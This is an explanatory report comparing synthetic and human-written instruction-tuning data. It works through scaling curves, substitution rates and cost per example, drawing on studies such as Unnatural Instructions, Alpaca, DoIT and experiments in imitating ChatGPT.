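# Synthetic and human-written instruction data: how fine-tuned models improve as each grows

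## What instruction data are and what closing the gap would mean

Developers first pretrain a large language model on an enormous body of text, training it to predict each next word from the words before it. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what someone asks. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. The usual remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on a much smaller collection of requests, each paired with a good answer. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described the method under that name and found that a large model tuned on some kinds of task also improved at kinds it had not been tuned on.

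Instruction data consist of examples that each pair an instruction with a response. One example in Dolly, a set that the software company Databricks released in 2023, has the instruction "which weighs more, cold or hot water?" and the response "Cold water weighs more than hot water". During training, the model takes the instruction as input and assigns a probability to each word of the response, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights to make that response more likely. If x is the instruction and y the response, training lowers the average of −log p(y | x) over the set. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

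That formula is the same whether a person or a model wrote x and y, so a developer can train on either kind of text, and model-written text costs far less. Experiments are needed to tell whether it improves a model as much as the same amount of human-written text, and whether using more of it makes up for any shortfall. The answer depends a good deal on exactly what one compares.

### Where the examples come from

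*Aya Dataset* (2024), a paper on multilingual instruction data, lists three common sources of instruction data: human-curated pairs, older language tasks put into templates, and model-generated instructions.

Templates were an early way to make instruction data. Wei and colleagues judged that building a large instruction set from scratch would take too many resources, so they took 62 existing public datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification and wrote ten templates by hand for each. A film review labeled "positive" becomes an instruction asking whether the review is positive or negative, with a one-word response. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review. About 620 templates could cover up to 30,000 examples per dataset. The weakness is that the tasks are ones researchers had chosen to build datasets for, and these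 differ somewhat from what people type into a chatbot.

The direct alternative is to have people write the examples. Databricks asked its 5,000 employees to do this, made a game of it, and collected 15,000 pairs, according to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). It told contributors not to use generative AI for either half of a pair. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) says that human-made sets are mostly of high quality but slow and expensive to make, and that people find it hard to keep thinking of new kinds of task. Dolly, the Databricks set, supports the point about expense more than the point about quality. Databricks kept the guidelines short so that employees would finish the job, and admits that rigour may have suffered. One response says William I became king of Holland in 1806 (it was Louis Bonaparte),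 and another defines a polygon as a "single dimensional plane". The chief executive also conceded to Tech Brew that the writers were mostly male employees of a tech company, with very few doctors or musicians among them. Human-written sets therefore vary in quality, and a synthetic set that matches one may fall well short of another.

A model can also generate instruction data. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 human-written pairs from an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They put examples from this set into prompts for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 similar instructions with responses for less than $500, or just under a cent each. The 175 pairs are the seed data. The model that generates the examples is the teacher, and the model trained on them (here Meta's LLaMA 7B) is the student.

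Yan's *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* describes the original Self-Instruct procedure. The procedure's prompt lists eight existing tasks and leaves a ninth line blank for the model to fill. In the first round, all eight are seed tasks. In later rounds, two are tasks the model wrote earlier, which lets the set drift away from the seeds. A filter removes any new instruction whose wording overlaps too much with one already in the set. The model then writes the responses, along with any material an instruction refers to. When one of the Self-Instruct researchers checked 200 of the results by hand, 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 54% of the examples were valid in every part. Yan was astounded that such data helped at all. The researchers' explanation was that even the wrong examples mostly had the right format or were partly correct.

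### Who wrote which half

An example may be called "synthetic" if a model wrote the instruction, the response or both. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) lists the author of each part for about a dozen datasets. Sorting datasets this way gives four categories.

| | A person wrote the response | A model wrote the response |
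|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote the instruction** | Dolly (15,011 pairs) | LMSYS-Chat-1M (1,000,000 conversations) |
| **A model wrote the instruction** | Instruction backtranslation (502,000 web passages before selection) | Alpaca (52,002 pairs) |

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million of the conversations that about 210,000 people had with 25 models over five months on a free website run by the researchers. People wrote the instructions, though the researchers found groups of near-identical prompts that they suspect came from scripts. They also noted that the prompts are valuable on their own, because a better model can write new answers to them.

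Instruction backtranslation, a method from Meta that Yan summarises, belongs in the bottom-left cell. Researchers cut self-contained passages out of web pages and had a model write an instruction that each passage could answer, so the human-written part is the response.

Many disputes about synthetic data arise because people have different combinations in mind of who wrote the instructions and who wrote the responses. Ma and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning still needs something of human origin. They varied who wrote the instructions, but every response in their datasets came from a model. Readers could therefore reasonably take the work as support for human data or as evidence that nobody needs to pay people to write answers.

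Current practice makes the sorting even harder. *Mimir* (2026) describes a small model whose developers built six pipelines to turn openly licensed sources into instruction data. An encyclopedia article, for example, becomes a set of questions with answers that a reader can check against the article. The developers also repaired flawed answers in existing instruction sets where others would have discarded them. A repaired answer to a question about a human-written article doesn't fit in a single cell, so the only safe course is to state where the question and the answer each came from.

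### When more examples can close a gap

Suppose a developer trains the same student several times, on 1,000 examples, then 2,000, then 4,000 and so on, and plots its test score against the number of examples. The result is a scaling curve. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, because each doubling of the data tends to add a similar amount to the score, at least for a while. In that case the curve is a straight line on the plot and has the form

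a + b log N

where N is the number of examples, a sets the height of the line and b its slope. (The logarithm is the natural one throughout.)

Now take two such curves with the same slope. The synthetic curve is S(N) = a + b log N, and the human curve is H(N) = a + g + b log N, so that at any equal number of examples the human data lead by g points. To catch up, the developer multiplies the synthetic count by some factor k, chosen so that S(kN) = H(N). The terms a and b log N cancel, which leaves b log k = g, and therefore

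k = exp(g/b).

With a gap of 3 points and a slope b of 2, the developer needs about 4.5 synthetic examples for each human-written one (k ≈ 4.5), whatever the size of the set. But k is very sensitive to the slope, and halving b to 1 raises it to about 20. Closing a small gap on a flat curve can therefore take more synthetic examples per human-written one than closing a wide gap on a steep curve.

Equal slopes are a generous assumption. If the synthetic curve has a lower slope c, the number M of synthetic examples that match N human ones is

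M = exp(g/c) · N^(b/c).

Because the exponent b/c is greater than 1, the number of synthetic examples needed to match each human example rises as the human set grows. If c is half of b and the two curves start level (g = 0), matching a thousand human examples takes a million synthetic ones, and matching ten thousand takes a hundred million. More synthetic data can still close the gap in principle, but the amount needed soon becomes impractical.

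In the remaining case, the synthetic curve has a ceiling, a score C that it approaches but never reaches. A finite amount of synthetic data can then match any human set that scores below C, but no amount can match one that scores at C or above. An experiment with 500 human examples could therefore suggest that synthetic data can replace human data, while an experiment with 50,000 human examples, using the same pair of datasets, could suggest that they cannot.

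With only a handful of measured points, it is hard to tell a ceiling from a low slope. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, fitted a curve of the form a + b log N to the scores of student models trained on synthetic data alone, where N is the number of examples. They then added 200 human-written examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score y, and used the fitted curve to estimate the size of the purely synthetic set that would have reached the same score, exp((y − a)/b). For one dataset the estimate was so large that they did not take it literally and read it as a hint that synthetic data alone might never reach that score. That seems right, because a logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so the fit will always give a finite size even if no amount of synthetic data would be enough.

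Test scores also have a ceiling of 100%. If both student models come close to it on an easy test, the gap between them disappears even though the synthetic data hasn't improved.

### Equal numbers and equal money

This report calls the factor k the substitution rate, meaning the number of synthetic examples that give the same score as one human-written example. Researchers can measure it in two ways, which need not agree. They can replace a whole human set with a synthetic one and see how large the replacement must be, or they can add a few human examples to an otherwise synthetic set, as Ashok and May did. The first 200 human examples may each be worth far more than the ten-thousandth, so a high rate from the second method doesn't mean that the same rate holds for a large human set.

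A comparison at matched count gives both students the same number of examples, so it tests the quality of each example, while a comparison at matched cost gives both the same budget. If a human example costs p times as much as a synthetic one, synthetic data are the better purchase as long as the substitution rate, the number of synthetic examples needed to match one human example, stays below p.

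Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate p. They put the price of a human example at about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and the price of a synthetic one at between one and two cents, based on the price of computing. For their chatbot task the ratio is close to 130 to 1, so $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones, and each human example would have to be far more useful for human data to win. Human data never won at equal budgets up to $1,000, though the gains from synthetic data leveled off after a few hundred dollars, while the better human sources needed $13,000 to become competitive. These prices are for preference data, which record the better and the worse of two responses. For part of the human data, people only chose between responses, and writing a good response from scratch probably costs more.

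Prices also differ between the cells of the table. Zheng and colleagues didn't pay their users. Their expense was several thousand hours of processor time to run the models, which a developer who downloads the prompts today doesn't have to pay for. Human-written instructions can therefore be almost free, but responses that people write to order rarely are.

The price of a synthetic example leaves out the human work that went into the teacher model. Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, belongs to OpenAI's InstructGPT line. According to OpenAI's account, which pelayoarbues reproduces in *Stanford Alpaca, and the Acceleration of on-Device Large Language Model Development*, labellers wrote demonstrations of the behaviour OpenAI wanted and ranked its models' outputs, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. Alpaca's 52,000 pairs cost under $500 because OpenAI had already paid those labellers.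 The 175 seed pairs are the visible human contribution, but very likely the smaller one. Self-Instruct is a partial exception because its teacher was GPT-3 without instruction tuning, though GPT-3 had also learned from text that people wrote. A developer setting a budget can ignore this earlier work and count only the low price. But an experiment with an instruction-tuned teacher cannot show that models could do without human data altogether.

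### Three claims that sound alike

"Synthetic data are as good as human data" can mean that a generated example improves a model as much as a human-written one. An experiment can test this by fine-tuning models on equal numbers of each, and the claim is false if the models trained on human-written examples perform better.

Closing the gap can also mean that a model fine-tuned on enough generated examples matches the score of one fine-tuned on a given human-written set. This is possible even if every generated example is worse than a human-written one, as long as the substitution rate is finite at that set size and the budget covers the generated examples needed.

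Closing the gap can also mean that a student trained on the synthetic set outperforms one trained on the seed data. This result is much easier to obtain than the other two, though people often cite it as if it established them. Alpaca has 297 generated pairs for every seed pair, so even if it took 200 generated pairs to teach as much as one seed pair, training on the full set would still work better than training on the 175 seeds. Much of the advantage may also come from the teacher model, which can supply a great deal of information that isn't in the seeds and uses them mainly as examples of what a task looks like.

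Databricks suggests using Dolly as seed data from which a large model could generate millions more instructions. If a model trained on those millions beat one trained on Dolly's 15,000 pairs, its developers would have good reason to use the larger set. They still wouldn't know how the generated set compares with 100,000 human-written pairs, because nobody would have paid people to write them.

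## Unnatural Instructions: equal numbers and equal cost

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, trained the same student model separately on growing amounts of human-written and generated data. They compared the scores at equal numbers of examples and at equal cost. A model wrote both the instruction and the response in every example of their generated dataset, which shares the paper's name. The human-written data came from an existing collection, Super-Natural Instructions. That collection also supplied their seed data and one of their four tests, so the scores need careful interpretation.

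### The human-written set

For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) put out a public call for language tasks, and 88 people contributed 1,616 of them, some as part of a university course. Each task has a written definition, a few worked examples and, on average, about 3,100 inputs with acceptable answers. Contributors could take the inputs and answers from existing datasets or make up simple puzzles, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Other contributors reviewed each submission, usually over four to six rounds. In a training example, the instruction is the definition plus one input, and the response is the answer.

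Wang, Mishra and colleagues held back 119 English tasks for testing and kept 757 for training. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer in the same order. Scores kept rising as they added training tasks. A 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 after all 757, a gain of about 2.3 points per doubling. Adding more examples per task stopped helping at about 64.

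### From 15 seeds to 240,670 examples

Honovich and colleagues took 15 examples from the training set of Super-Natural Instructions and split them into five groups of three. Each prompt to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, contains one group under the headings "Example 1" to "Example 3" and ends with the heading "Example 4", which the model follows with a new task. Each example has a task description, an input and a line listing any limits on the answer (for instance, that it must be "True" or "False"), but no answer.

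To get a different task each time from the same prompt, the researchers let the model choose its words at random, excluding only the least likely ones. They discarded results that lacked one of the three parts, copied the prompt or duplicated an earlier result. The same model wrote the responses in a separate step, always choosing the most probable word, because the researchers wanted correct answers more than varied ones. They then deleted the line about limits from each example, which left a core set of 68,478 examples.

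Finally, the researchers had a model reword each task description, usually in two ways. The new versions are often shorter and more casual, such as "What is the punchline to the following joke?" Many core examples share a description and differ only in the input, so the researchers paired each rewording with every input for that description, which brought the total to 240,670 examples. The added examples phrase the requests differently but contain no new inputs or answers.

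The researchers checked 200 random examples from the core set by hand and found 113 (56.5%) correct in every part. Nine had a task description that made no sense, 35 had an input that did not fit the task, and 43 had a wrong response. Some of these verdicts are debatable, such as marking "False" as the wrong answer to whether Santa Claus lives at the North Pole. The researchers also argued that many faulty examples can still be useful for training, and cited a puzzle whose clue is a capital city on two continents and whose response is "Istanbul, Turkey". That example has more wrong with it than they thought, because Istanbul lies on two continents but Turkey's capital is Ankara.

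The variety of the examples is more impressive than their accuracy. The 200 examples covered 117 distinct tasks, 85 of which appeared only once. Honovich and colleagues also used an automatic similarity measure to compare 10,000 random pairs of examples from each dataset. To their surprise, the inputs generated from 15 seeds resembled one another less than the inputs in the human set did.

### Equal numbers

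Honovich and colleagues trained one copy of an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 64,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions and another, with identical settings, on 64,000 from their core set. They trained a third copy on the full set, which includes the rewordings. The tests gave the models worked examples only where a task's own instructions contained some.

| Test | No instruction tuning | 64,000 human-written | 64,000 generated | 240,670 generated, with rewordings |
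|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions, unseen tasks | 24.3 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0 held-out tasks | 40.2 | 44.0 | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 0.0 | 10.2 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, question format | 0.7 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| LMentry | 20.6 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 50.7 |

The T0 tasks are six sets of reasoning questions from an earlier project, BIG-bench Hard is a collection of 23 difficult tasks, and LMentry tests elementary language skills. With equal numbers of examples, the model fine-tuned on human-written data scores 2.1 points higher on the test from the same collection as that data. The model fine-tuned on generated data scores 7.4 points higher on LMentry and 5.8 points higher on BIG-bench Hard in its original format. The other two differences are small, and the researchers give no margin of error for any of these scores.

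The paper's introduction reports larger gains, 18 points on BIG-bench Hard and 16 on LMentry. Those figures are for the third student, which trained on nearly four times as many examples as the human-data student. The larger training set doesn't explain all of the extra gain, because on LMentry the reworded data also beat the core data when the number of examples was equal.

The retrained human baseline was an important control. Wang, Mishra and colleagues had released Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on about 75,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions. It scores 45.6 on that collection's test when given only the task definitions. Honovich and colleagues got 54.0 from the same collection with a slightly different T5, a different sample and smaller training batches. If they had compared their model only with Tk-Instruct, the generated data would have appeared 6 points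 better on the human set's own test. The change in training setup raised the score by 8.4 points, four times the difference between human and generated data.

The human-written data win by a clear margin only on this test, probably because tests generally favour the data they resemble. Here the training and test tasks come from the same contributors, who worked under the same rules. A model trained on these tasks learns to expect a long formal definition and to give a short answer in a set form, and ROUGE-L rewards answers that match the reference word for word. The rewordings offer some evidence for this explanation, since they made the requests less like those in Super-Natural Instructions, and the score on that test fell by 2.6 points while three of the other four scores rose. The generated data also had part of this advantage because the seeds came from the same collection. The experiment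 cannot show how much of the 2.1-point difference comes from familiar style and how much from better examples.

### The curves

Honovich and colleagues then trained students on subsets of each dataset, from 250 to 64,000 examples, and plotted their scores on the Super-Natural Instructions test and on LMentry. In each case the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples N, as in a + b log N. They had worried that one teacher with a handful of prompts would soon produce repetitive examples, but at 64,000 examples there was not enough repetition to flatten the curve.

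The model trained on human-written data may have been closer to its limit. The researchers kept validation tasks out of the training data, which would leave about 650 of the 757 English training tasks. That makes nearly 100 examples per task in a set of 64,000, and Wang, Mishra and colleagues had seen no benefit beyond 64 per task. Another 64,000 examples of the same tasks would probably have added little, so further improvement would have needed new tasks. Judging by the audit, generated examples do add new tasks.

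### Equal cost

At OpenAI's prices in December 2022, the researchers put the cost of a generated example at $0.02 in the core set and $0.01 in the full set. For human work they used the lower end of an earlier estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per example, which excludes the cost of designing the task and building the software. A budget of $1,280 then buys

1,280 / 0.02 = 64,000 generated examples, or

1,280 / 0.50 = 2,560 human-written ones.

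On the Super-Natural Instructions test, the student with 64,000 generated examples scores 51.9. With 64,000 human-written examples the score is 54.0, but the budget now covers only one twenty-fifth of them. If the human curve has the form a + b log N, dividing N by 25 lowers the score by b log 25, or about 3.2b. The generated data win at equal cost if that loss is larger than the original lead:

3.2b > 2.1, so b > 0.65.

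A slope of 0.65 means about 0.45 points per doubling, which is a very low threshold for a dataset of this size. The human curve exceeded it, since Honovich and colleagues found the generated data ahead at equal cost even on this test. At $1.00 per human example, the threshold drops to 0.37 points per doubling. The generated data already lead at equal numbers on LMentry, so no calculation is needed there.

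The two results on the human set's own test are compatible because one human-written example helps more there than one generated example, but less than 25 generated examples.

The $0.50 price is largely hypothetical, however. Many examples in Super-Natural Instructions came from existing datasets, and anyone can download the collection for free. New tasks would cost money, and a task that takes several rounds of expert review surely costs far more than 50 cents. The comparison is therefore between what OpenAI actually charged and an estimate of what crowdworkers would have charged for something similar.

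The result also depends on the budget. At $0.50 each, 64,000 human-written examples cost $32,000, which would pay for 1.6 million generated ones. Honovich and colleagues never trained on nearly that many, and it would be rash to extend their straight line to 25 times as much data. In the fixed-budget experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, synthetic data stopped producing gains after a few hundred dollars of spending.

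Training on a small amount of human data can also make a model worse. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on summaries that people had compared, its win rate against reference summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 examples, which would cost about $300. The win rate recovered to its starting point only at about 6,000 examples, for which they budgeted $7,800.

### A retest on other tests

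In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA 13B separately on each of a dozen instruction datasets and averaged its scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, languages, coding and open-ended requests. The model averaged 26.9 when trained on Unnatural Instructions and 20.9 when trained on the human-written Super-Natural Instructions, although the human-written set had more examples (96,913 against 68,478).

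That supports the original finding, with reservations. Most of the 6-point difference comes from BIG-bench Hard, where training on the human set cut the model's score from 39.3 to 4.5 and training on the generated set cut it to 33.7. Without that test, the averages are 25.5 for the generated set and 24.2 for the human set. Training on either set also made the model worse than plain LLaMA at mathematics and coding. The responses in both sets are very short, and neither set does much to prepare a model for open-ended requests.

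Other human-written data did better than either. Dolly, with only 15,011 examples, averaged 30.5, and Open Assistant, with about 35,000 conversations, averaged 36.9. Unnatural Instructions beat one well-known human dataset that was poorly suited to these tests, but it would have scored below Dolly despite having more than four times as many examples. At the prices above, Dolly would have cost about $7,500, compared with $1,370 for the generated core set.

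### How much human labour?

Unnatural Instructions describes its method in the subtitle as instruction tuning with "(Almost) No Human Labor", and estimates that a person could write the 15 seeds in about an hour. But the student trained on generated data also relied on human help that the seed count doesn't include.

During training, the researchers scored each student every 100 steps on 1,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions and kept the best version. The student with generated data therefore relied on 1,000 human-written examples as well as the 15 seeds, though it never trained on them. The choice of seeds also affected the score. In a smaller test with 2,000 generated examples, four of the five seed groups gave scores between 46.0 and 46.9, and the other gave 41.9. Only one of that group's three examples listed the permitted answers, and the teacher mostly left such lists out of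 the tasks it generated. Changing the seeds can therefore make a larger difference than the one between human and generated data in the main experiment.

As with Alpaca, the largest human contribution came through the teacher model, here text-davinci-002. OpenAI fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7, the top score, according to the company's account in *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

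Honovich and colleagues measured how much this fine-tuning mattered by using the original GPT-3, without instruction tuning, as the teacher. They trained students on 2,000 examples, repeated each run three times and scored the results on the validation examples.

| Who wrote the task and input | Who wrote the response | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
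| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

Untuned GPT-3 invented tasks nearly as well as its tuned successor, text-davinci-002, and using its tasks lowered the student model's score by 4.5 points. When GPT-3 also wrote the responses, the student was almost useless. This suggests that the human work behind text-davinci-002 was helpful for writing instructions but essential for writing responses.

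But the score of 4.1 probably understates GPT-3's ability. The researchers found that its responses often began with the correct answer and then, instead of stopping, continued into repetition or digressions. A student model that learns to do the same gets a very low ROUGE-L score even if it starts with the right answer. Cutting off each response after the first line might have recovered much of the loss, but the researchers only mention such fixes and did not try them. Self-Instruct, from the same month, got usable responses from untuned GPT-3. So "almost no human labour" is wrong as a description of this dataset, but the experiment doesn't establish that the method needs a teacher trained on human demonstrations.

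### Prices and teachers in 2026

These models are now obsolete, and the ratio of 25 to 1 has since moved a long way in favour of generated data.

*Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) reports that generating 17,880 question-and-answer pairs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cost $14.34. It estimates that writing them by hand would cost about $6,000, assuming that an easy pair takes one minute, a hard one takes fifteen, and a writer earns $30 for an eight-hour day. At $30 an hour, the same work would cost about $47,000.

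Developers can now choose teacher models that are cheaper still or much better. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives that model's off-peak price as $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Its weights are public, under a licence that permits commercial use. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's frontier model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If an example like those in Unnatural Instructions takes 1,000 tokens of prompt and 150 of generated text, the 64,000 examples that cost $1,280 in 2022 would cost about $15 from DeepSeek's model and about $900 from OpenAI's, not counting any text that either model generates while reasoning.

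| One example | Written by people | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Task with a short response, 2022 | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.02 |
| Question and answer, GPT-4.1 | $0.33 at $30 a day, $2.65 at $30 an hour | $0.0008 |
| Two responses and a preference between them, 2026 | $1.30 | $0.010 to $0.019 |
| Task with a short response, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | | $0.00024 |
| Task with a short response, GPT-6.2 Astra | | $0.014 |

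The human prices are all estimates, and none falls the way prices in the generated column do. The preference data from Banerjee and colleagues look expensive for 2026 because most of the money went on checking. Generating their chatbot conversations cost less than $16 in total, while having a second model compare each pair of responses 32 times cost $1,053. Developers who want checked examples can still expect to pay about a cent each with a method like this one.

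Teachers have improved as well. In 2022 Wang, Mishra and colleagues measured OpenAI's InstructGPT at 52.1 on their test, with two worked examples in every prompt. The T5 student reached 51.9 with none, so it had little more to learn from imitating that teacher. Today's cheap models are far stronger. Franzen reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher on benchmarks than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, leading commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A teacher like that should make far fewer of the errors found in the 2022 audit, so each example would be more useful as well as cheaper.

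Generated data have become about 80 times cheaper relative to human-written data, but the gap in performance that an equal budget can close has little more than doubled. If a human-written example costs $0.50 and a generated one $0.00024, the same budget buys about 2,000 times as many generated examples. On a logarithmic curve with slope b, that can make up a gap of b log 2,000, or 7.6b points. At the old price ratio of 25, the figure was 3.2b. This calculation assumes that the curve keeps rising far beyond the 64,000 examples that Honovich and colleagues tested.

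## Two early experiments in which more synthetic data did not help

In Unnatural Instructions, the student's score was still rising when the researchers ran out of generated examples at 64,000. But in two other experiments from 2023, the students gained little or nothing as the researchers added synthetic data, and they got worse on some tests. A weak teacher cannot explain this, since GPT-4 wrote the responses in one experiment and ChatGPT in the other.

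### A human-checked dataset in Chinese

In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues built DoIT, a dataset of over 40,000 examples in ten categories, which they call abilities. The biology, history and Chinese questions came from school exams, the coding problems from a programming website, the creative writing requests from users of the researchers' own system, and most of the rest from existing research datasets.

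Two annotators checked every example, and both had to approve it. The share that passed ranged from 22.8% to 98.3%, depending on the ability. Where too few passed, another annotator revised or answered the question, and two more people checked the result. The annotators, all native speakers with degrees, spent more than 1,000 hours on this.

The synthetic dataset was public and paired Alpaca's instructions with new responses from GPT-4. The researchers trained on up to 41,000 of these examples, without putting them through the same human checks.

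DoIT is better described as human-checked than human-written. Its mathematics examples come from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The researchers used ChatGPT to translate these into Chinese. The role-play examples come from BELLE, which generated its data with ChatGPT. These two sources make up about 30% of the full dataset, so some of the benefit attributed to human data in the experiment came from synthetic data that people had checked.

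### The two curves

The students were versions of Chinese-LLaMA, Meta's LLaMA with further pretraining on Chinese text. The researchers drew equal numbers of examples from the ten abilities and roughly quadrupled the total at each step, from 10 to 10,000. They trained students of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on DoIT, but only the two smaller sizes on the synthetic data. The researchers trained each student for at least 15 passes through its data, kept the version that scored best on a validation set, and tested it on 100 questions per ability, plus three professional exams that DoIT does not cover.

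On average across these tests, the students trained on DoIT kept improving up to 10,000 examples. Those trained on synthetic data stopped improving steadily after 2,560 examples, and at 41,000 they still scored close to random guessing on most abilities.

Even human-checked data did not improve every ability. Scores for coding, biology and history rose with both the amount of data and the size of the model. Logical reasoning and dialogue understanding improved with more data, but a larger model made little difference. Creative writing improved early and then leveled off, and mathematics improved only slightly. Ethics and role-play did not improve with more data or a larger model, and the researchers suspected that fine-tuning on examples was the wrong method for those two abilities.

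An earlier version of the paper also reports results for mixtures of the two kinds of data. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter student on the Chinese part of AGIEval and on CMMLU, two public collections of exam questions. The table gives its scores after 15 passes through the training data, with no worked examples in the prompt. "Rebalanced" means the researchers cut ethics and role-play to 64 examples each and replaced the removed examples with ones for other abilities.

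| Training data | AGIEval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human-checked, equal shares | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 human-checked, rebalanced | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| 40,000 human-checked | 38.9 | 37.5 |
| 40,000 human-checked + 2,560 synthetic | 39.9 | 37.7 |
| 40,000 human-checked + 41,000 synthetic | 34.4 | 35.3 |

The last row is the experiment's worst result for synthetic data. On both tests, adding 41,000 synthetic examples erased the student's entire gain from 30,000 more human-checked ones. Adding only 2,560 synthetic examples seems to help slightly here, but it lowered the CMMLU score by 0.7 points when the prompt included five worked examples, so the benefit may be noise.

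In their 2023 abstract, the researchers wrote that human data could keep improving a model as the volume grew and that synthetic data could not. The version published in 2025 still shows the two curves, but its abstract discusses only how abilities differ in their response to data and model size. Dropping the general claim was sensible, because the experiment is weak evidence for it.

### An exam from the same sources

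The test questions came from the same sources as DoIT, and the same annotators handled both. For most abilities, each question had one correct answer, and a program compared the student's output with it. In DoIT, the response to a multiple-choice question is a single letter. A student trained on thousands of such examples learns to give a letter, whereas one trained on GPT-4's responses to general requests has had little training in this. When the latter scores close to chance, it may lack knowledge of biology, or it may have some but fail to answer in the required form.

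Both students started from the same pretrained model, so they began with the same knowledge of biology. DoIT's 1,000 biology questions can add only a little to that. Much of what the better student learned was probably how to take the exam.

Open-ended questions needed another method. For these, people made altered copies of the reference answer. Some had small errors, such as a conversation that recommends Justin Bieber's jazz music where the original had Billie Holiday's. Others were well written but ignored the request. The student scored a point if it assigned the original a lower perplexity than every altered copy. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and the usual definition is

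PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(gₜ | i, g₍<ₜ₎)),

where i is the instruction, g the answer, gₜ its t-th token and T the number of tokens. (The paper prints the formula without the 1/T. If the researchers computed it that way, short answers had an unfair advantage.)

This method could favor the students trained on DoIT, because the reference answers resemble their training data. The advantage is probably limited, since an altered copy with one wrong name keeps nearly all the original's wording, so familiarity makes both texts more probable and mostly cancels out. A more serious weakness is that the tests never required the students to write anything, although GPT-4's responses to Alpaca's instructions are examples of how to write a helpful reply.

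The tests are also too small to measure single abilities precisely. With 100 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, enough to hide a slow improvement in ethics or role-play. The average over ten abilities has a margin of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall difference between the two datasets.

AGIEval and CMMLU are a better check because the researchers did not write them, but they are also exams. AGIEval's Chinese part includes questions from LogiQA, a collection of logic problems, and a later edition of LogiQA was DoIT's largest source, with 12,951 examples. The three professional exams, for teachers, physicians and planners, had only 40 questions each. DoIT did better on those too, so its benefit carried over to new subjects, but these results don't show that it extended beyond exams.

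Unlike Honovich and colleagues, Song and colleagues did not run a different kind of test, where the result might have reversed. The result often did reverse in the studies gathered in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*. Some student models trained on synthetic data handled new tasks as well as those trained on human data, or better, even though the synthetic data contained errors. The survey attributes this to the variety of the synthetic tasks, but finds no general answer to whether variety or quality matters more.

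The Chinese experiment shows only that 41,000 general-purpose instructions are a poor substitute for 10,000 exam-like ones for training a model to pass Chinese exams. To test whether the data's origin matters, the researchers would have needed to have GPT-4 generate exam questions in the same form.

### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) tested such claims by varying the amount of data and the model they fine-tuned. They tried both general-purpose and test-like synthetic data in English.

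The general-purpose dataset combined about 50,000 conversations shared on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection called HC3, and 10,000 exchanges from two Discord servers. People therefore wrote most of the instructions, and ChatGPT wrote the responses. The instructions were varied, so repetition cannot explain why more of this data did not help. On a measure of shared wording, the average instruction was 8% similar to its nearest neighbor, compared with 61% in Super-Natural Instructions.

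The researchers did not train a student on human-written responses. They could have, because HC3 also contains human answers to the same questions, but they used only ChatGPT's. Their results are therefore evidence about whether more synthetic data helps, but not about whether human data would have helped more.

The researchers trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and HumanEval (programming). The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On all four tests, LLaMA 13B did the same or worse after imitation training, and more data did not help.

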